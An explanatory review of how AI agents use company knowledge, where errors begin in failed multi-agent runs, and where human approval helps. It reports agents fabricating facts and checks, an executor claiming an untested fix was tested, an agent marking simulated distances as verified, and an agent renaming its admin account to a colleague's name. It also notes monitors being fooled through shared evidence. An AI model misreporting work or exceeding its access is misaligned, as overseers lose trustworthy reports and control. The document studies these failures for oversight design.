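- Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, reads the code that produces a table. It can discover, for example, that a table counts only traffic from OpenAI's own ChatGPT products, which the column names don't reveal.

The program then converts the descriptions into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. For each question, the agent uses the embeddings to retrieve only the few descriptions that seem relevant.

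The agent can also search internal documents in Slack, Google Docs and Notion, where staff discuss launches, outages, code names and the agreed formulas for important measures. A separate service checks which documents the employee may see. If the agent has no description of a table, or only an old one, it queries the table directly to see what it contains.

In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, an employee asked why the use of connectors, which link ChatGPT to other services, had dipped in December. The agent traced the dip to a logging fault that had undercounted usage since 13 November 2025. The customer example depended on the same kind of fact, but in this case someone had left a written record that the agent could access.

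The agent also gains organisational knowledge from employees' corrections, which it offers to save either for the person who made them or for everybody. In one case, the agent couldn't select the data from a particular experiment because the filter had to match an exact string in the experiment's settings, which nobody could have guessed from the table. Once the filter was saved, later users didn't have to explain it.

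Xu and colleagues also compare how the agent handled one question, about daily users of ChatGPT's image generator, with and without this memory. The agent took 1 minute and 22 seconds with the memory and was still working after 22 minutes and 41 seconds without it. This is a single example, chosen by the people who built the system. They write that the layers of context dramatically reduce errors, but they publish no error rates.

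When a request is unclear, the agent asks the user to clarify. If the user doesn't reply, it uses a default, such as the last seven or 30 days for a question about growth. It lists its assumptions beside the answer. This works well for a date range, which any reader can see and change. It is riskier for a term like "active customer", because a reader who doesn't know that two definitions exist has no reason to object to the one the agent picked.

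### What written knowledge added at Anthropic

*How Anthropic enables self-service data analytics with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports results for a similar system. The company gives its agents "skills", which are folders of written instructions on which tables to trust, how to combine them and which mistakes to avoid. An agent opens these folders when it needs them. Claude answered no more than 21% of the company's test questions correctly without the skills and more than 95% with them. A follow-up, *Self-service data analytics in Slack* (Peng and Zhao, 2026), names two further ingredients: an agreed set of formulas for the company's measures, and the test suite itself.

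The low score is probably due mostly to missing knowledge of the company rather than weak analysis. To count active users, an agent has to know which actions make a user active, whether to leave out fraudulent accounts and how many days to look back. An excellent analyst who was new to the company would also get many of these questions wrong.

The high score also needs some caution. Anthropic's data team maintains both the instructions and the tests, and it adds users' corrections to both. At first the team didn't let a department announce the agent to its staff until the agent scored about 90% on that department's questions, so people kept improving the instructions until it passed. The agent will probably do worse on questions that nobody anticipated. Anthropic warns that even a perfect score wouldn't rule out wrong answers. The company also has a commercial interest in the subject because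 it sells Claude.

Other tests suggest that the form of the knowledge matters a great deal. The team gave the agent access to thousands of files of past queries from dashboards and analysts' notebooks, and checked that it read them before answering. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. The files contained the answers to about 80% of the questions the agent got wrong, but it was no more likely to correct itself on these than on the rest, because it couldn't tell which old query matched the new question.

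The team also had a language model write definitions of the company's measures from raw tables and old queries. The definitions looked plausible, but they reproduced the ambiguities that the team wanted to remove, and the agent did worse with them than with a smaller set that people had selected. Anthropic now recommends that Claude draft the documentation and that a person own each definition. This supports treating a disputed definition as a decision for a person, because the old queries show that colleagues have counted revenue in several ways but not which way the company wants to count it from now on.

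Written knowledge also goes out of date quickly. In the first month after launch, accuracy on Anthropic's tests fell from about 95% to about 65%, as the data changed and nobody updated the instructions. The team then began storing the instructions alongside the code that builds the tables, so that one change can update both. It also added an automatic warning for when somebody changes a reporting table but not its instructions. About 90% of changes to the data now include a change to the instructions.

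Anthropic leaves some judgement to people. In the template for its main skill, it tells the agent to present only the data when a question calls for a product decision, and to name the team that has to make it. A person must sign off anything meant for the company's leadership. Each answer ends with a note giving its source, the age of the data and the team that owns them. Anthropic admits that it still has no robust way to catch a plausible wrong answer that nobody questions.

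### Planners who change demand forecasts

Documents and saved corrections describe the past, but much of what a company's staff know concerns the coming weeks. Demand forecasting shows how well they use that knowledge. Companies that make or sell thousands of products use software to predict each product's sales next month from its past sales. Planners then change some of the predictions because of things they know, such as an upcoming promotion or a customer's plans.

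In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies with actual outcomes. In three of the companies, planners' changes to the forecasts improved accuracy on average. Larger changes tended to improve accuracy more, while smaller ones often reduced it. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones.

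*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), the working paper behind the study, gives detailed figures for four companies. Three were manufacturers of medicines, food and household goods that forecast monthly, and the fourth was a retailer that forecast weekly. For each product and period, Fildes and colleagues had the software's forecast, the final forecast and the actual sales, mostly from 2004 and 2005. They also watched the forecasting process, in which staff from marketing, sales, production and forecasting usually met to review the software's forecasts using promotion plans, weather forecasts and customer information.

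The manufacturers changed between 61% (the household-goods company) and 92% (the food company) of their forecasts. The retailer changed 14% in one product group and 8% in another. Exceptional events can hardly explain a rate of 92%, so some of these changes must have had other reasons.

The table shows the error as a percentage of actual sales, before and after the planners' changes. The mean leaves out the most extreme values.

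| Companies and direction of change | Forecasts changed | Mean error, before → after | Median error, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 4,013 | 29.1% → 39.6% | 20.2% → 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 3,392 | 46.9% → 26.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% |
| Retailer, upward | 3,049 | 32.1% → 64.9% | 21.2% → 43.2% |
| Retailer, downward | 2,409 | 40.9% → 28.5% | 25.0% → 20.9% |

Downward changes helped on both measures. At the retailer, upward changes roughly doubled the error. The manufacturers' upward changes reduced the median error slightly but raised the mean, which suggests that many forecasts improved modestly while a smaller number became much worse.

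Part of this contrast comes from dividing the error by actual sales, which penalises forecasts that are too high more than forecasts that are too low. If the forecast is 200 and sales are 100, the error is 100%, but if the forecast is 100 and sales are 200, it is only 50%. Sales also can't exceed stock, so a forecast that is too low could lead the shop to stock too little, which would keep sales close to the forecast.

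The share of changes in the right direction avoids the first of these problems. Fildes and colleagues split the changes at the median size for each company and direction, reasoning that planners make large changes when they trust their information.

| Companies | Small upward | Large upward | Small downward | Large downward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | 55% | 74% | 63% | 79% |
| Retailer | 36% | 61% | 77% | 82% |

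When the retailer's planners raised a forecast slightly, they were wrong about the direction almost two-thirds of the time. Their large downward changes were in the right direction 82% of the time.

### Why the right direction isn't enough

Let n be the change that a forecast needed, which is actual sales minus the software's forecast, and let a be the change that the planner made. The final forecast is closer to the truth than the original when |n − a| < |n|, which means

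0 < a/n < 2

A change to the forecast helps if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice as large as it should have been. Suppose the software predicts 1,000 units and the company sells 1,200. Adding fewer than 400 units improves the forecast, but adding 500 makes it worse.

When planners raised forecasts, they often moved them in the wrong direction or too far. Among the manufacturers' upward changes, 34% went in the wrong direction and 32% went too far in the right one. At the retailer, the shares were 51% and 32%. Only 17% of the retailer's upward changes were in the right direction but too small. Of the inaccurate changes, only this kind always improves a forecast. Fildes and colleagues interpret the pattern as optimism about sales.

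At the manufacturers, 33% of the changes planners made just after a change in the wrong direction also went the wrong way, about the same as the usual rate of 32%. This suggests that planners were not simply right about an event but wrong about its timing, because in that case one wrong-way change should seldom follow another.

The retailer's results also cast doubt on how much its planners contributed. For products whose forecasts planners lowered, the final forecasts had a median error of 20.9%, while repeating last week's sales would have had a median error of 14.7%. Fildes and colleagues suggest that planners may have been responding to a poor formula rather than to information about the market. For products whose forecasts planners raised, more than half of one week's error tended to reappear the next week. Software can correct that pattern from the sales record alone, without organisational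 knowledge.

These data are about 20 years old, and the software used simple methods. A modern system that reads the promotion calendar would leave planners less information to add, so the gains from their downward changes might well shrink, but it would not correct their optimism.

### Asking for a fact or accepting a number

A planner who can override a forecast freely enters a single number. That number reflects what she knows about coming events, how strongly she expects them to affect sales, what she thinks of the software and perhaps what her manager would like to see. Nobody who sees the number can separate these influences. Fildes and colleagues cite earlier research at a multinational in which 92% of forecasters thought organisational politics influenced their forecasts.

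An agent could instead ask for the fact it lacks. In an invented example, software forecasts that a company will sell 1,000 bottles of a shampoo in June. The planner knows a supermarket chain will promote the shampoo in the second week, so she raises the forecast to 1,600. The company sells 1,280. She was right about the promotion, but she added 600 bottles when the forecast needed only 280 more, so her forecast missed by 320 bottles and the software's by 280.

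Now suppose the agent asks the planner only which promotions are coming, where and when. It finds that six earlier promotions with the same chain raised monthly sales by 20% to 30%, and it forecasts 1,250. The planner provides the same knowledge in less time, and the agent estimates the size of the effect, which she got wrong, from the sales data.

A fact has other advantages over a number. A colleague can check the promotion against the contract with the supermarket. The agent can use the same fact in the forecasts for the brand's conditioner, or in a later analysis of why sales jumped in June. If the promotion doesn't happen, the company knows which piece of information was wrong.

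Experiments that Fildes and colleagues review are consistent with this distinction. Participants often changed forecasts when they had no extra information, apparently because they saw patterns in random variation. In an experiment by Lim and O'Connor, they kept doing so while a screen showed them that their changes reduced accuracy and cost them money. Changes based on a real event, such as a promotion, tended to help if the information was reliable and random variation didn't hide the event's effect. But those participants still supplied numbers, and the four companies let planners make any change they liked. The argument for asking about facts is therefore an inference from where planners went wrong, because the study didn't compare the two methods.

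Asking planners questions also has limits. If the supermarket chain has never promoted the shampoo before, the agent has no past effect to apply, and the planner's estimate may be the best available. A list of questions misses whatever its author didn't think of. A company could add one open question about anything else that might affect sales, and still let planners override the forecast when the change is large and they give a written reason. The figures support allowing large changes, although planners who learn of a minimum size might exaggerate to reach it.

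### Will companies still need to ask?

Agents may need to ask people for such knowledge less and less. Bakal (2026) argues in *Knowledge Activation* that the way companies organise their knowledge, rather than the ability of the models, now holds agents back. Senior engineers spend their time supplying context that agents and new colleagues lack and correcting their wrong guesses. Bakal proposes breaking the knowledge into small units, or skills, that each specify what to do, which tools to use and what limits apply. Yahoo has deployed 87 of these skills. In an anonymous survey, 67 of its engineers estimated that the skills saved them an average of 2.6 hours a week.

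The survey measured engineers' opinions, not whether their work improved, and Bakal works at Yahoo. But Anthropic's figures point the same way. Agents now also help write the documentation. Every few hours, one of Anthropic's agents searches staff discussions for phrases that suggest someone is correcting a wrong answer, then drafts a change to the instructions and sends it to the person responsible for that subject. In such a system, people should have to answer each question only once.

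Giving agents more written material doesn't always help, though. Bakal cites one study in which files of background information cut the running time of programming agents by 28%, and another in which such files lowered the agents' success rate and raised costs by more than 20%. Anthropic once revised its instructions three times, and each version did worse than the one before as the text grew longer.

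A stronger objection is that some organisational knowledge isn't in any document. If a client phones on Tuesday to say that it will leave, no document contains that fact on Monday. Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) add in *A Practical Guide to Agentic AI Transition in Organizations* that companies rarely document their informal rules or how staff handle exceptions. They base this on their experience of building agent systems rather than on measurements, and some of them work for firms that sell such projects. Still, Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues (2026) report much the same in *From More to Better*, which came out of a meeting of data scientists from universities and companies including Netflix, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. They describe knowledge about past experiments as often tacit or scattered, if anyone wrote it down at all.

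Chou and colleagues agreed that such records are valuable but disagreed about how much to demand of the people who write them. Some wanted teams to state their hypothesis and expected mechanism before every test. Others replied that compulsory forms produce false precision and careless answers from annoyed colleagues. One compromise was to reward teams that enter their planned treatments and main measures by calculating their sample size automatically.

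People may also disagree about the knowledge itself. Chou and colleagues imagine two agents that analyse the same experiment equally well but use different groups of users or different periods. Both may be correct, because they answer slightly different questions, and the organisation has to determine which question matches its decision. If the people in charge haven't done so, searching the organisation's documents won't provide the answer.

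Working with AI can also create knowledge that nobody records. Sankaran and Banerjee (2026), in *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI*, gave three teams of four AI researchers 100 minutes to produce a paper with tools such as Claude and ChatGPT. Members worked in AI sessions that their teammates couldn't see. In one team, Claude drafted a summary full of acronyms that other members didn't understand. In another, one member decided alone how to merge everyone's results. Observers logged 33 exchanges with AI, but for 27 they had no record of whether the team accepted the output. The study had no comparison group without AI, nobody graded the papers, and the short deadline may explain much of the trouble. Even so, an agent in one person's session can't use a decision that exists only in another person's session.

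Shared memory like OpenAI's would address this, but it would add a new risk. Xu and colleagues describe employees saving a correction for the whole company, and they mention no approval by the person responsible for the data. An employee who is confident but wrong could then give everyone the same mistaken starting point. At Anthropic, the person responsible for the subject has to accept a change that the correction agent proposes, so people approve the shared knowledge instead of each analysis. If 200 analyses rely on a definition and checking it takes two hours, the check adds only 36 seconds per analysis, but an error it misses affects all 200.

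## Ninety-five failed agent runs: where errors enter a pipeline

A wrong definition in a company's shared instructions enters a pipeline before any agent starts work. To find where other errors enter, Wang and colleagues searched the logs of 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems for the step where each run first went wrong.

Eighty-eight of the runs come from Who&When, a collection of 184 failures that Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) published with *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* The agents had to answer questions that required web searches, files or calculations. Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs four specialist agents, produced 29 of these runs. CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a new team for each question, produced the other 59. The last seven runs come from the small hand-labelled part of another collection, MAD, which includes programming tasks.

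An AI model, Claude, read each log in full and filled in a form with 38 fields. It recorded the origin, which is the earliest mistake whose consequences reached the final failure, and the symptom, which is the step at which the team delivered the wrong result or the run ended. It also recorded whether anything in the log contradicted the error before the symptom, whether anyone noticed, and what happened next. Each entry points to a step in the log, so a reader can look it up. Wang and colleagues did not have people fill in the same form for comparison.

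### One run from start to finish

Wang and colleagues illustrate the method with a run of HyperAgent, a team led by a planner. The task was to fix a bug that let one slider stop other controls from responding in Matplotlib, a charting library. The planner handed work to a navigator four times and to an editor once, and the team changed the code.

An executor then wrote and ran a test that opened a window and waited for someone to move the sliders. Nobody moved them, so the only output was a routine message about fonts. The executor noted that a person would have to operate the chart by hand, but its report to the planner listed the steps of a manual test, concluded that the problem "has been resolved" and ended with "The above output is just an example". The planner thanked it for the results, declared that the solution "has been tested" and ended the task.

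The error began in the executor's report, which mixed a hypothetical result with a real one. The log held two pieces of contrary evidence, the font message and the executor's closing sentence, and the planner had received the second. The symptom is the claim that the team tested the repair. A user who reads only that claim has no reason to doubt it, and would have to open the output of the test to see that no test took place. (The repair may even work. The claim is wrong either way.)

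### Where the errors began

The table shows the phase in which the error began in each of the 95 runs.

| Phase | What the agents do in it | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the task | Establish the goal, limits and permissions | 13 | 14% |
| Planning | Choose or revise a plan, or delegate work | 24 | 25% |
| Execution | Run tools, code or other agents | 34 | 36% |
| Reading results | Interpret what came back and record it | 10 | 11% |
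| Checking | Judge whether the work is right or complete | 9 | 9% |
| Recovery | Retry, plan again or pass the problem on | 4 | 4% |
| Delivery | Hand over the result | 1 | 1% |

In 40 runs, an agent made a wrong decision despite having enough information. In 25, it made something up, such as a fact or a check it never carried out. Some agents gave a tool a placeholder, such as the file path "path_to_local_copy", and the tool reported success. In ten runs, an agent misread or dropped a result. Ten of the 13 errors in setting the task occurred because CaptainAgent's manager gave its team a garbled or different question, so the agents never saw the original.

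The shares probably depend a good deal on the models. The CaptainAgent teams, which account for most of the fabrications, ran on an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The newer lead agent in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues caught its sub-agents' fabrications.

In the Who&When runs, the median error origin was 18% of the way through the run. That is about the second step of a typical CaptainAgent run and the sixth of a typical Magentic-One run. The median distance from origin to symptom was 5.5 steps, or 67% of the run, and the longest was 126 steps.

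Part of this gap follows from the definitions, because Claude looked for the earliest mistake that mattered and a team usually delivers its answer at the end. Three experts had also marked the "decisive" step in each Who&When run, the first step whose correction would have led to success. Without using their labels, Claude chose the same step in 40 of the 88 runs, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. Where Claude chose an earlier step, the plan or the team's list of facts usually already contained the wrong assumption, and the team acted on it at the decisive step.

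The human labels are themselves uncertain. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of them before they conferred. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rechecked 29 of the runs in *DoVer* and found the label doubtful in 14. In nine of those, the agents had tried several strategies and made a different mistake in each, so no single step explains the failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses this problem with a test set that keeps several experts' views of each failure. The figure of 0.18 is therefore imprecise, but it is still good evidence that errors tend to begin early.

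Early errors are an argument for having a person read the plan, though the table also limits what that can achieve. Only 37 of the 95 errors (39%) began while agents were setting the task or planning. Someone who approves the first plan could catch at most those, and in practice fewer, because agents also revise their plans in the middle of a run. The other 58 errors began later. (The experiments in the next section vary when a person steps in, and so test this more directly.)

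### Evidence that no agent used

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the symptom appeared. In 60 of those 68 (88%), the evidence reached an agent that did nothing about it. No agent mentioned the evidence in 41 of these runs, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. In seven runs, agents acted on the evidence, but the runs still failed.

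An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs (31%). Agents responded to some sign of trouble in 34 runs, usually by replanning or trying again. Four of these responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it. For instance, Magentic-One's orchestrator detected that it was in a loop, made a new plan and then entered a different loop.

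The study can't show how often agents recover from errors, because its collections contain only failed runs. If a response had removed the error, the run might well have succeeded and been left out, so the result of none in 34 sounds worse than it is. Agents did repair other mistakes in these runs. In most of the 11 cases where Claude placed the origin after the experts' decisive step, the agents had corrected the mistake the experts marked and failed because of another one.

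The 72% figure has a similar weakness. Successful runs probably contain contradictions too, such as an outdated web page that an agent rightly ignored. Without data on those runs, nobody can work out how many false alarms a check for unused evidence would raise (f in the formula for the value of an oversight point).

### How errors pass from one agent to another

An error typically passed through five recorded stages between its origin and its symptom. Most often, an agent formed a wrong belief and sent it to a second agent, which acted on it. Errors planted in experiments spread the same way. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), a false statement in the first agent's instructions passed from one agent to the next in systems where agents work in a chain.

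An agent is more likely to accept a false claim when several other agents repeat it. If each mention independently has a 30% chance of convincing the agent, the chance that at least one of three mentions does so is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

An agent that coordinates the others and checks their work may interrupt the spread of errors. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and agent arrangement, with five arrangements in all. In the "independent" arrangement, agents work in parallel without communicating, and a program joins their answers without comparing them. In the centrally coordinated one, an orchestrator assigns the work and cross-checks the results.

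| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Failure rate relative to a single agent | Trace-level error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate with one another | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Central coordination | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Coordination plus direct contact | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The last column contains the paper's best-known result, that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centrally coordinated ones 4.4 times. Kim and colleagues estimated this factor from the amount of text in the logs, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause, so it doesn't mean 17 times as many wrong answers. The third column, calculated here from the average success rates, shows that independent agents failed 18% more often than a single agent, while centrally coordinated ones failed about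 as often. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of failure rates at roughly 1.1 to 1.3 for multi-agent systems. Once they took other features of coordination into account, amplification no longer predicted performance.

A coordinator still reduced particular kinds of error. The rate at which agents lost track of something already established was 8.3% under central coordination and 24.1% when they worked independently. The benefit also depended on the task. On financial analysis, the task closest to a company's pipeline, central coordination raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. On a planning game in which each step depends on the one before, it lowered the success rate from 56.8% to 28.2%. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

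Central coordination has its own weakness, because everything passes through one agent. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, an experiment cited by Wang and colleagues, researchers introduced faults into the messages between agents. Teams without a hierarchy still completed 53% of their tasks, because the evidence could arrive by another route, while chains and hierarchies completed about 3%. In a human-agent team, the coordinator is a convenient point for human oversight, but the person there needs access to the original results as well as the coordinator's summary.

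### What a reviewer of the final report sees

Of the 95 runs, 23 ended without an answer, which any reader would notice. The other 72 ended with a wrong result that may look just like a right one.

A reader who suspects a problem learns little about its cause from the symptom. In 44 runs, the agents checked something that was wrong and passed it. The underlying error was a bad decision in 16 runs, a fabrication in 16, a garbled handover in six, a misread result in four and a faulty brief in two. To find the cause, a reviewer might have to examine the plan, a source, a message between agents or the original question.

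In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in the full Who&When collection, the model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a "final answer" that no agent had written. The human experts blamed the failure on an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of those 25 runs.

Zhang and colleagues report that their three experts spent 84 hours tracing the 184 failures to their causes, about 27 minutes for each. The experts already knew that every run had failed, whereas a company's reviewer first has to find out which runs failed.

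A report can be easier to check if it links each statement to its source. Kosmos, a system of agents that analyses a dataset and reads the scientific literature for up to 12 hours, writes reports in which each statement cites a paper or a piece of analysis. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, asked scientists to confirm or refute 102 statements from three of these reports, using their own analysis or literature search and without seeing Kosmos's sources. The numbers of statements below are inferred from the published percentages.

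| Type of statement | Accurate | Statements | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 55 | 8 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 28 | 5 |
| Synthesis of the two | 57.9% | 19 | 8 |
| All | 79.4% | 102 | 21 |

A reviewer with little time should start with the synthesis statements. These 19 statements make up less than a fifth of the total but contain 8 of the 21 errors. Links to sources also help least here, because a conclusion can be wrong even when both of its sources are right. Finding the other 13 errors would still require repeating the analysis or searching the literature.

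The synthesis figure is based on 19 statements, so the true accuracy could plausibly lie between 36% and 77%. The company that makes Kosmos led the study and describes the three reports as representative without saying how it chose them. Newer models may do better than those of 2025.

### Could automatic checks catch the errors instead?

The study gives some support to the view that, if the evidence is usually in the log, perhaps another AI model should read it instead of a company's analysts. For each run, Claude judged which kinds of check could have reached and detected the error, and which would have been the most direct.

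| Check | Could have reached the error | Most direct check |
|---|---|---|
| Independent AI judge that reads the unused evidence | 74% | 11 runs |
| Terms of the task, fixed at the start | 67% | 17 runs |
| Comparing beliefs with the files, web pages or databases concerned | 43% | 17 runs |
| Rule that stops a run that is getting nowhere | 40% | 14 runs |
| Recorded source for every stored fact | 38% | 20 runs |
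| Human review | 33% | 0 runs |
| Tests | 21% | 8 runs |

These are an AI model's opinions about what would have worked. Wang and colleagues didn't rerun the agents with any of the checks in place. Their human review category covers only cases where a person receives a summary of the evidence and proposed actions, and can veto them or pass them on. Having the person who asked the question write down what counts as an answer falls under the second row.

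Ma and colleagues did re-run failed tasks. Their system, DoVer, picks a likely point of failure, edits the plan or an instruction there and lets the agents continue. It rescued 18% of the failures on one set of questions, 28% on another and 49% on a set of maths problems. These re-runs used models that are now old, and they are stronger evidence than the table. But most failures remained, and DoVer only works on runs that somebody already knows have failed.

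An automatic judge also has to be independent, meaning that the errors it misses are unrelated to those other checks miss. Two checks that each miss 30% of errors will together miss 9% if that holds, but 24% if the second misses 80% of what the first missed. Using a different model isn't enough to prevent this overlap. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Zanolini of AI monitors that approve payments, in which every reliable way of fooling the monitors used a source of evidence they shared. The checking agent in the customer example failed for the same reason.

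The 27 runs without contrary evidence in the log are harder for such a judge. It might find the missing fact elsewhere, such as on the web, but not if only two people in billing remember it. In 12 of the 95 runs, the agents should have asked for clarification and didn't. A judge can detect that a question has two meanings, but the person who asked it has to say which one she meant.

Such cases are probably more common in companies than in these collections, which consist mostly of questions with one correct answer. Answering them doesn't require anyone to decide what an "active customer" is, or whether a finding justifies a discount. The runs also involved no people, so no error could begin with a manager's instruction halfway through.

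None of the 95 runs changed a system that other people use, but Wang and colleagues describe a separate run that did. In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own administrator account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and then reported 81 times that it was waiting for a reply. Restarting the agent from an earlier point would not have changed the name back. Giving the agent read-only access to the staff directory would have prevented the change. Software can enforce that limit, but someone with authority over the directory has to decide on it before the run begins.

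## Two experiments on where to require approval

Errors in the 95 failed runs tended to begin early, which is a reason to put an approval gate near the start of a pipeline. But no person took part in those runs, so they can't show how much a gate would help or where it would help most. Two experiments from 2026 tested this more directly by varying where approval was required. One ran a research pipeline with seven levels of human involvement. In the other, small teams analysed archaeological data under different rules about who had to approve what. Both experiments used substitutes for live people, with prepared instructions in place of an expert in the research pipeline and a language model playing the human colleagues in the archaeology teams.

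### Seven degrees of involvement

*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which agents turn a research idea into a finished paper in 23 stages. In stages 1 to 8 the agents define the topic, search and screen the literature and form hypotheses. In stages 9 to 15 they design an experiment, write and run the code, analyse the results and decide whether to proceed, adjust the experiment or go back for a new hypothesis. In stages 16 to 23 they write, review and revise the paper and check its citations.

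The pipeline already checks much of its work automatically. Three agents debate the hypotheses: one proposes bold ideas, one checks whether the available computers can test them, and one looks for weaknesses. Another three debate the results. The software also keeps a register of every number the experiments produced. It rejects a draft if the abstract or results section contains a number that isn't in the register, and it does not start a draft if the experiments produced no usable measurement.

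Liu and colleagues ran the pipeline on ten machine-learning topics, such as how best to combine several prediction models. They ran each topic once under each of seven regimes, for a total of 70 runs. Finished papers were scored from 1 to 10 and needed at least a 5 to be accepted.

| Regime | Stages at which it pauses | Papers finished | Mean score | Papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | None | 8 | 4.03 | 2 (25%) |
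| Pre-Experiment | Literature screening (5), hypotheses (8), experiment design (9) | 8 | 4.28 | 3 (37.5%) |
| Post-Experiment | Result analysis (14), paper draft (17), final quality check (20) | 6 | 5.08 | 3 (50%) |
| Gate-Only | Literature screening (5), experiment design (9), final quality check (20) | 10 | 5.03 | 5 (50%) |
| CoPilot | All six of the stages named above (5, 8, 9, 14, 17, 20) | 8 | 7.27 | 7 (87.5%) |
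| Thorough | The ends of the pipeline's eight phases | 7 | 4.86 | 3 (42.9%) |
| Step-by-Step | All 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 5 (50%) |

(The numbers of accepted papers follow from the published percentages.)

Liu and colleagues conclude that targeted help at a few important points "consistently outperforms" both full autonomy and approval at every step.

### How much the rates can bear

CoPilot's acceptance rate of 87.5% covers only the eight papers it finished, seven of which reached the threshold. Every rate in the experiment leaves out unfinished runs. If those count as failures, as they would for someone who needs a usable analysis, CoPilot succeeded on seven of the ten topics, Gate-Only and Step-by-Step on five each, and full autonomy on two. CoPilot still comes first, but its lead over Gate-Only and Step-by-Step, which finished every paper, shrinks to two topics.

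Chance can produce large differences in samples this small. If CoPilot and Step-by-Step were equally good, a gap at least as wide as the one between seven of eight and five of ten would arise about 15% of the time. For CoPilot against Full-Auto, the figure is about 4%. The scores are more persuasive than the acceptance rates. On matched topics, CoPilot's papers scored 2.16 points higher than Step-by-Step's and 3.21 points higher than Full-Auto's.

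The gap between Post-Experiment and Full-Auto suggests how much the results vary by chance. Post-Experiment receives no guidance before stage 14, so until then it is the same as Full-Auto, yet it finished six papers and Full-Auto finished eight. Of the 13 unfinished runs across all regimes, 11 stopped at stage 17 because the software found no usable measurement to write about. The causes included missing software, a dataset that wouldn't load and designs too ambitious for the time allowed. Most such faults arise before Post-Experiment's first pause, and Liu and colleagues explain that late guidance can't create evidence that the experiments failed to produce. That explains why Post-Experiment finished no more papers than Full-Auto, but not why it finished fewer. The difference of two papers is probably chance, so a difference of two accepted papers elsewhere in the table could be too.

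### What the guidance contained

One of the ten topics concerned cross-validation, in which an analyst repeatedly holds back part of the data to test a model on it. The agents had to find out which method works best when data are scarce. Under Full-Auto, they compared eight methods, and all eight produced the same result, with zero bias and zero variance. An automatic checker flagged the identical results, but the run continued. The register of numbers didn't flag the zeros because they were real outputs. The pipeline produced a complete paper, but its results couldn't show which method works best.

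In the CoPilot run, the system had prepared instructions to check that the methods gave different results, that the slowest method could finish in the available time, and that the logs supported every claim in the paper. This run found real differences among nine methods. Its paper scored 8.0, compared with 4.0 for the paper from the autonomous run.

An experienced researcher might well have asked for the same checks. But the instruction to look for differences addresses exactly the fault that ruined the autonomous run, and Liu and colleagues don't say whether they wrote the instructions before or after they saw autonomous runs fail. If they wrote them afterwards, they had hindsight that a company's reviewer wouldn't have. A script also gives the same good advice every time, whereas a busy person might approve the plan after a quick look. The experiment therefore measures how much expert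 advice helps once the pipeline receives it, but not how often a human reviewer would think of that advice.

The scoring may also have favoured CoPilot. The pipeline's own quality check at stage 20 scored the cross-validation papers, and Liu and colleagues name no other judge for the papers in the table. If the same check scored all of them, CoPilot had an advantage, because its instructions told the system to keep claims within the evidence and the check gives higher scores to papers that do so.

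Liu and colleagues used more independent judges for a separate comparison on 25 topics, which covered the code, the experiments and the analysis but not the finished paper. Two AI reviewers graded each result against a detailed list of criteria. CoPilot scored 0.648 out of 1 and Full-Auto 0.596. More than three-quarters of that gap came from the analysis of results, which counts for half the score. The rest came from slightly better code and slightly more successful runs. So guidance still helped, and it helped most with interpretation, but the gain was far smaller than the jump from 4.03 to 7.27. (The two comparisons measure different things, so the judges may explain only part of the contrast.)

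### Better placement or more help?

CoPilot paused more often than Gate-Only, Pre-Experiment and Post-Experiment, and less often than Thorough and Step-by-Step. No other regime had the same six pauses in different places, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of pauses from the effect of their position.

Three of the regimes have three pauses each, so the number of pauses is constant across them. Their mean scores were 4.28 with early pauses, 5.08 with late ones, and 5.03 for Gate-Only, which has two early pauses and one late one. Given how much chance affects these scores, the position of the pauses made little detectable difference.

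Combining early and late pauses raised the mean score by much more than the sum of their separate gains. Compared with full autonomy, early pauses alone added 0.25 points and late pauses alone added 1.05, a total of 1.30. CoPilot, which has both, added 3.24. Liu and colleagues explain that the two kinds of guidance address different failures. Early guidance makes the experiment feasible. On one topic, it cut a design from 240 combinations of conditions to 60. Late guidance keeps the conclusions consistent with what the agents measured.

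A simple model shows why early and late pauses together might help more than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a paper succeeds only if its design is feasible and its claims are sound, and that each has an independent 50% chance of being true. Without help, 25% of papers succeed. Fixing only the designs or only the claims raises that to 50%, and fixing both raises it to 100%. The actual success rates were 25% with no pauses, 37.5% with early pauses, 50% with late pauses and 87.5% with both. These rates resemble the model's, but each is based on only six to eight papers, so the resemblance could be due to chance.

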